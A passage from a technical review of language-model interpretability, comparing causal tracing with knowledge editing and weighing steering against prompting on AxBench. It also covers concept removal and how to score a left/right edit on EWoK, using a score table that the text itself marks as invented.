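Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little room for it to do better at the traced layer. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection when they measured success on paraphrases or effects on similar subjects. They also tried variants of the editing task, including erasing and strengthening facts. The tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

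They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, one layer can override another. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the logit of "Seattle". If an edit makes layer 20 add 5 to the logit of "Paris", the answer may change even though layer 20 never held the original fact.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found a similar problem with attention heads in Alpaca-7B, using questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. Probes selected 16 of the model's 1,024 heads as the likely location of truthfulness. Simple steering worked much better at these heads than at 16 random ones, which looked like good evidence that truthfulness was located there.

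Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible change at each set of heads. Random heads now worked about as well as the selected ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning across all heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

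This result is less extreme than it sounds. The method changes only the chosen heads, but the strength of each change depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so a change to a random head may use information from the other heads. The selected heads also kept a small advantage when the model scored fixed answers instead of writing its own.

#### Replies and later tests

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing is a poor guide to editing, but attribute this to the kind of component it finds. Tracing measures only effects on the output, so it tends to find components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. The researchers instead looked for the earlier MLP layers that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject. For athletes and their sports, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy in predicting the sport rose rapidly.

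Fine-tuning only these layers in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters gave more robust edits than tracing or fine-tuning the whole model. The old answers were harder to recover through multiple-choice questions or further training. If the final-token neurons that Han and colleagues found only hold answers, editing them could leave the underlying knowledge intact.

Two recent studies suggest that the usefulness of tracing depends on the model and the wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. In LLaDA, tracing effects and edit success followed almost the same pattern across layers (rank correlation 0.98). In Dream, the two patterns differed, although three ways of locating facts agreed closely with one another. These are averages over facts, so even the LLaDA result doesn't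 show that tracing a particular fact reveals the best layer for editing it.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced knowledge of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. A measurement this unstable could hardly predict the best layer to edit, which may partly explain the missing correlation.

#### What this means for location as an explanation

Tracing shows where a run carries information about the fact, which may not be where a researcher can change the answer by editing, so Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing gives wrong locations. Editing the "boss" neurons therefore wouldn't settle whether the model normally uses them for "boss", whether the edit succeeded or failed.

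This objection has less force against ordinary activation patching. An edit can write anything that produces the desired answer, whereas a swap between two natural inputs inserts only activations that the model produced. Evidence for where a concept is should therefore come mainly from swaps and ablations. Hase and colleagues also tested only simple facts, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, so location could still help with other kinds of knowledge.

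### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model write about a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, using 500 concepts and two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

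A separate test measured how well each method detects a concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are averages over both models:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| A direction trained for both detection and steering (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
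| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and its lead was larger in the 9-billion-parameter model. The probe's direction was among the best for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. With every steering method, the model followed the instruction less well as the steering strength increased.

Steering may have more potential than these scores suggest. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse features come close to LoRA on this benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels them. However, LoRA still scored well below prompting in the original comparison.

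AxBench tests whether a concept appears in the response, which a prompt can ask for directly, but not whether the model reasons differently with the concept. A model that mentioned "left" in every sentence would get a high concept rating even if it got the piano's location wrong. Prompting's advantage on AxBench is therefore weak evidence about which method would best change or repair a model's knowledge of left and right.

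### Removing a concept

A negative steering strength doesn't remove the difference between left and right, since it only pushes the model towards "right". To remove the difference along a direction $w$ of length 1, we can give every input the same position $c$ along it:

$$h \leftarrow h - (w^{\top}h - c)\,w$$

Suppose $c$ averages 5 for "left" inputs and 3 for "right" inputs. Setting $c$ to 0 moves both past the usual value for "right", so the model may favour "right". Setting it to 4, the midpoint, is more neutral. Even then, the model may hold the same information along other directions, or retrieve it again from the word "left" earlier in the prompt.

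A model can also stop giving an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. Guo and colleagues check for this by asking about the edited facts in a multiple-choice format and by training probes on the model's activations. They also retrain the model on the original answers for half of the edited facts and test it on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so if the model also recovers the original answers for the other half, that suggests it still had the knowledge.

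This last test is less informative for concepts, because a model that relearns "left" from sentences about pianos should be able to apply it to bakeries even if the removal was complete. The number of examples the model needs to relearn the concept would be more informative, since very rapid recovery suggests that much of the concept remained.

### Measuring a selective change

A test of an edit should cover the target concept, new wordings, closely related concepts, distant domains and fluency. As with patching, accuracy won't reflect an effect too small to change the answer. Hase and colleagues measure the change in the probability of the desired answer as a fraction of the largest possible change. An edit that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.6 achieves half of the possible increase of 0.8.

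Automatic measures of fluency can miss damage too. When Meng and colleagues measured how repetitive the edited models' texts were, ROME scored about the same as fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes, but human judges found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent. Edit success also depends on test conditions, and it fell sharply under conditions closer to real use in a study by Yang and colleagues cited in *Through the Looking Glass* (2026).

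#### A left/right edit scored on EWoK

Suppose a researcher wants to edit a model so that it can no longer tell left from right but is otherwise unchanged. If the edit works, the model's score on EWoK's left/right items should fall to 0.5, which is chance. A score near zero would mean that the edit had reversed the concept in some contexts instead of removing it, for example in "turns left" but not in "the piano is left of Ali".

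These items cannot detect an edit that consistently swaps left and right. If Ali turns left, the piano in front ends up on the right, and swapping the two words gives another true statement. To detect the swap, the researcher needs items that connect left and right to something else, such as compass directions in "Ali faces north and turns left. Ali now faces west."

Here are invented scores for two edits:

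| Items | Before | Goal | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right, wordings used to make the edit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Left/right, new wordings | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Other spatial relations | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Physical relations, such as bigger/smaller | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| The other nine domains | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Edit A affects only the wordings used to make it, much like the verb edits on PEP3k. Edit B removes the left/right distinction but also damages other spatial knowledge. A single score for the spatial domain would combine the first three rows and hide this difference. The domain has only 245 items, built from 49 templates, so the researcher should generate more before interpreting small drops. EWoK also doesn't test free writing, so the researcher should test fluency separately.

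The editing studies by Meng, Gupta and Hase predate EWoK, and AxBench uses its own concepts and ratings. The closest experiment is the ablation study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, which used only two of EWoK's 11 domains and didn't target individual concepts.

The left/right experiment would also need controls. One is to repeat the edit on the same number of randomly chosen components of the same kind, with the same amount of training. If those edits are just as selective, locating the concept gave no practical advantage. Another is to fine-tune the whole model on the same pairs, which would show whether restricting the change to the located components reduces side effects.
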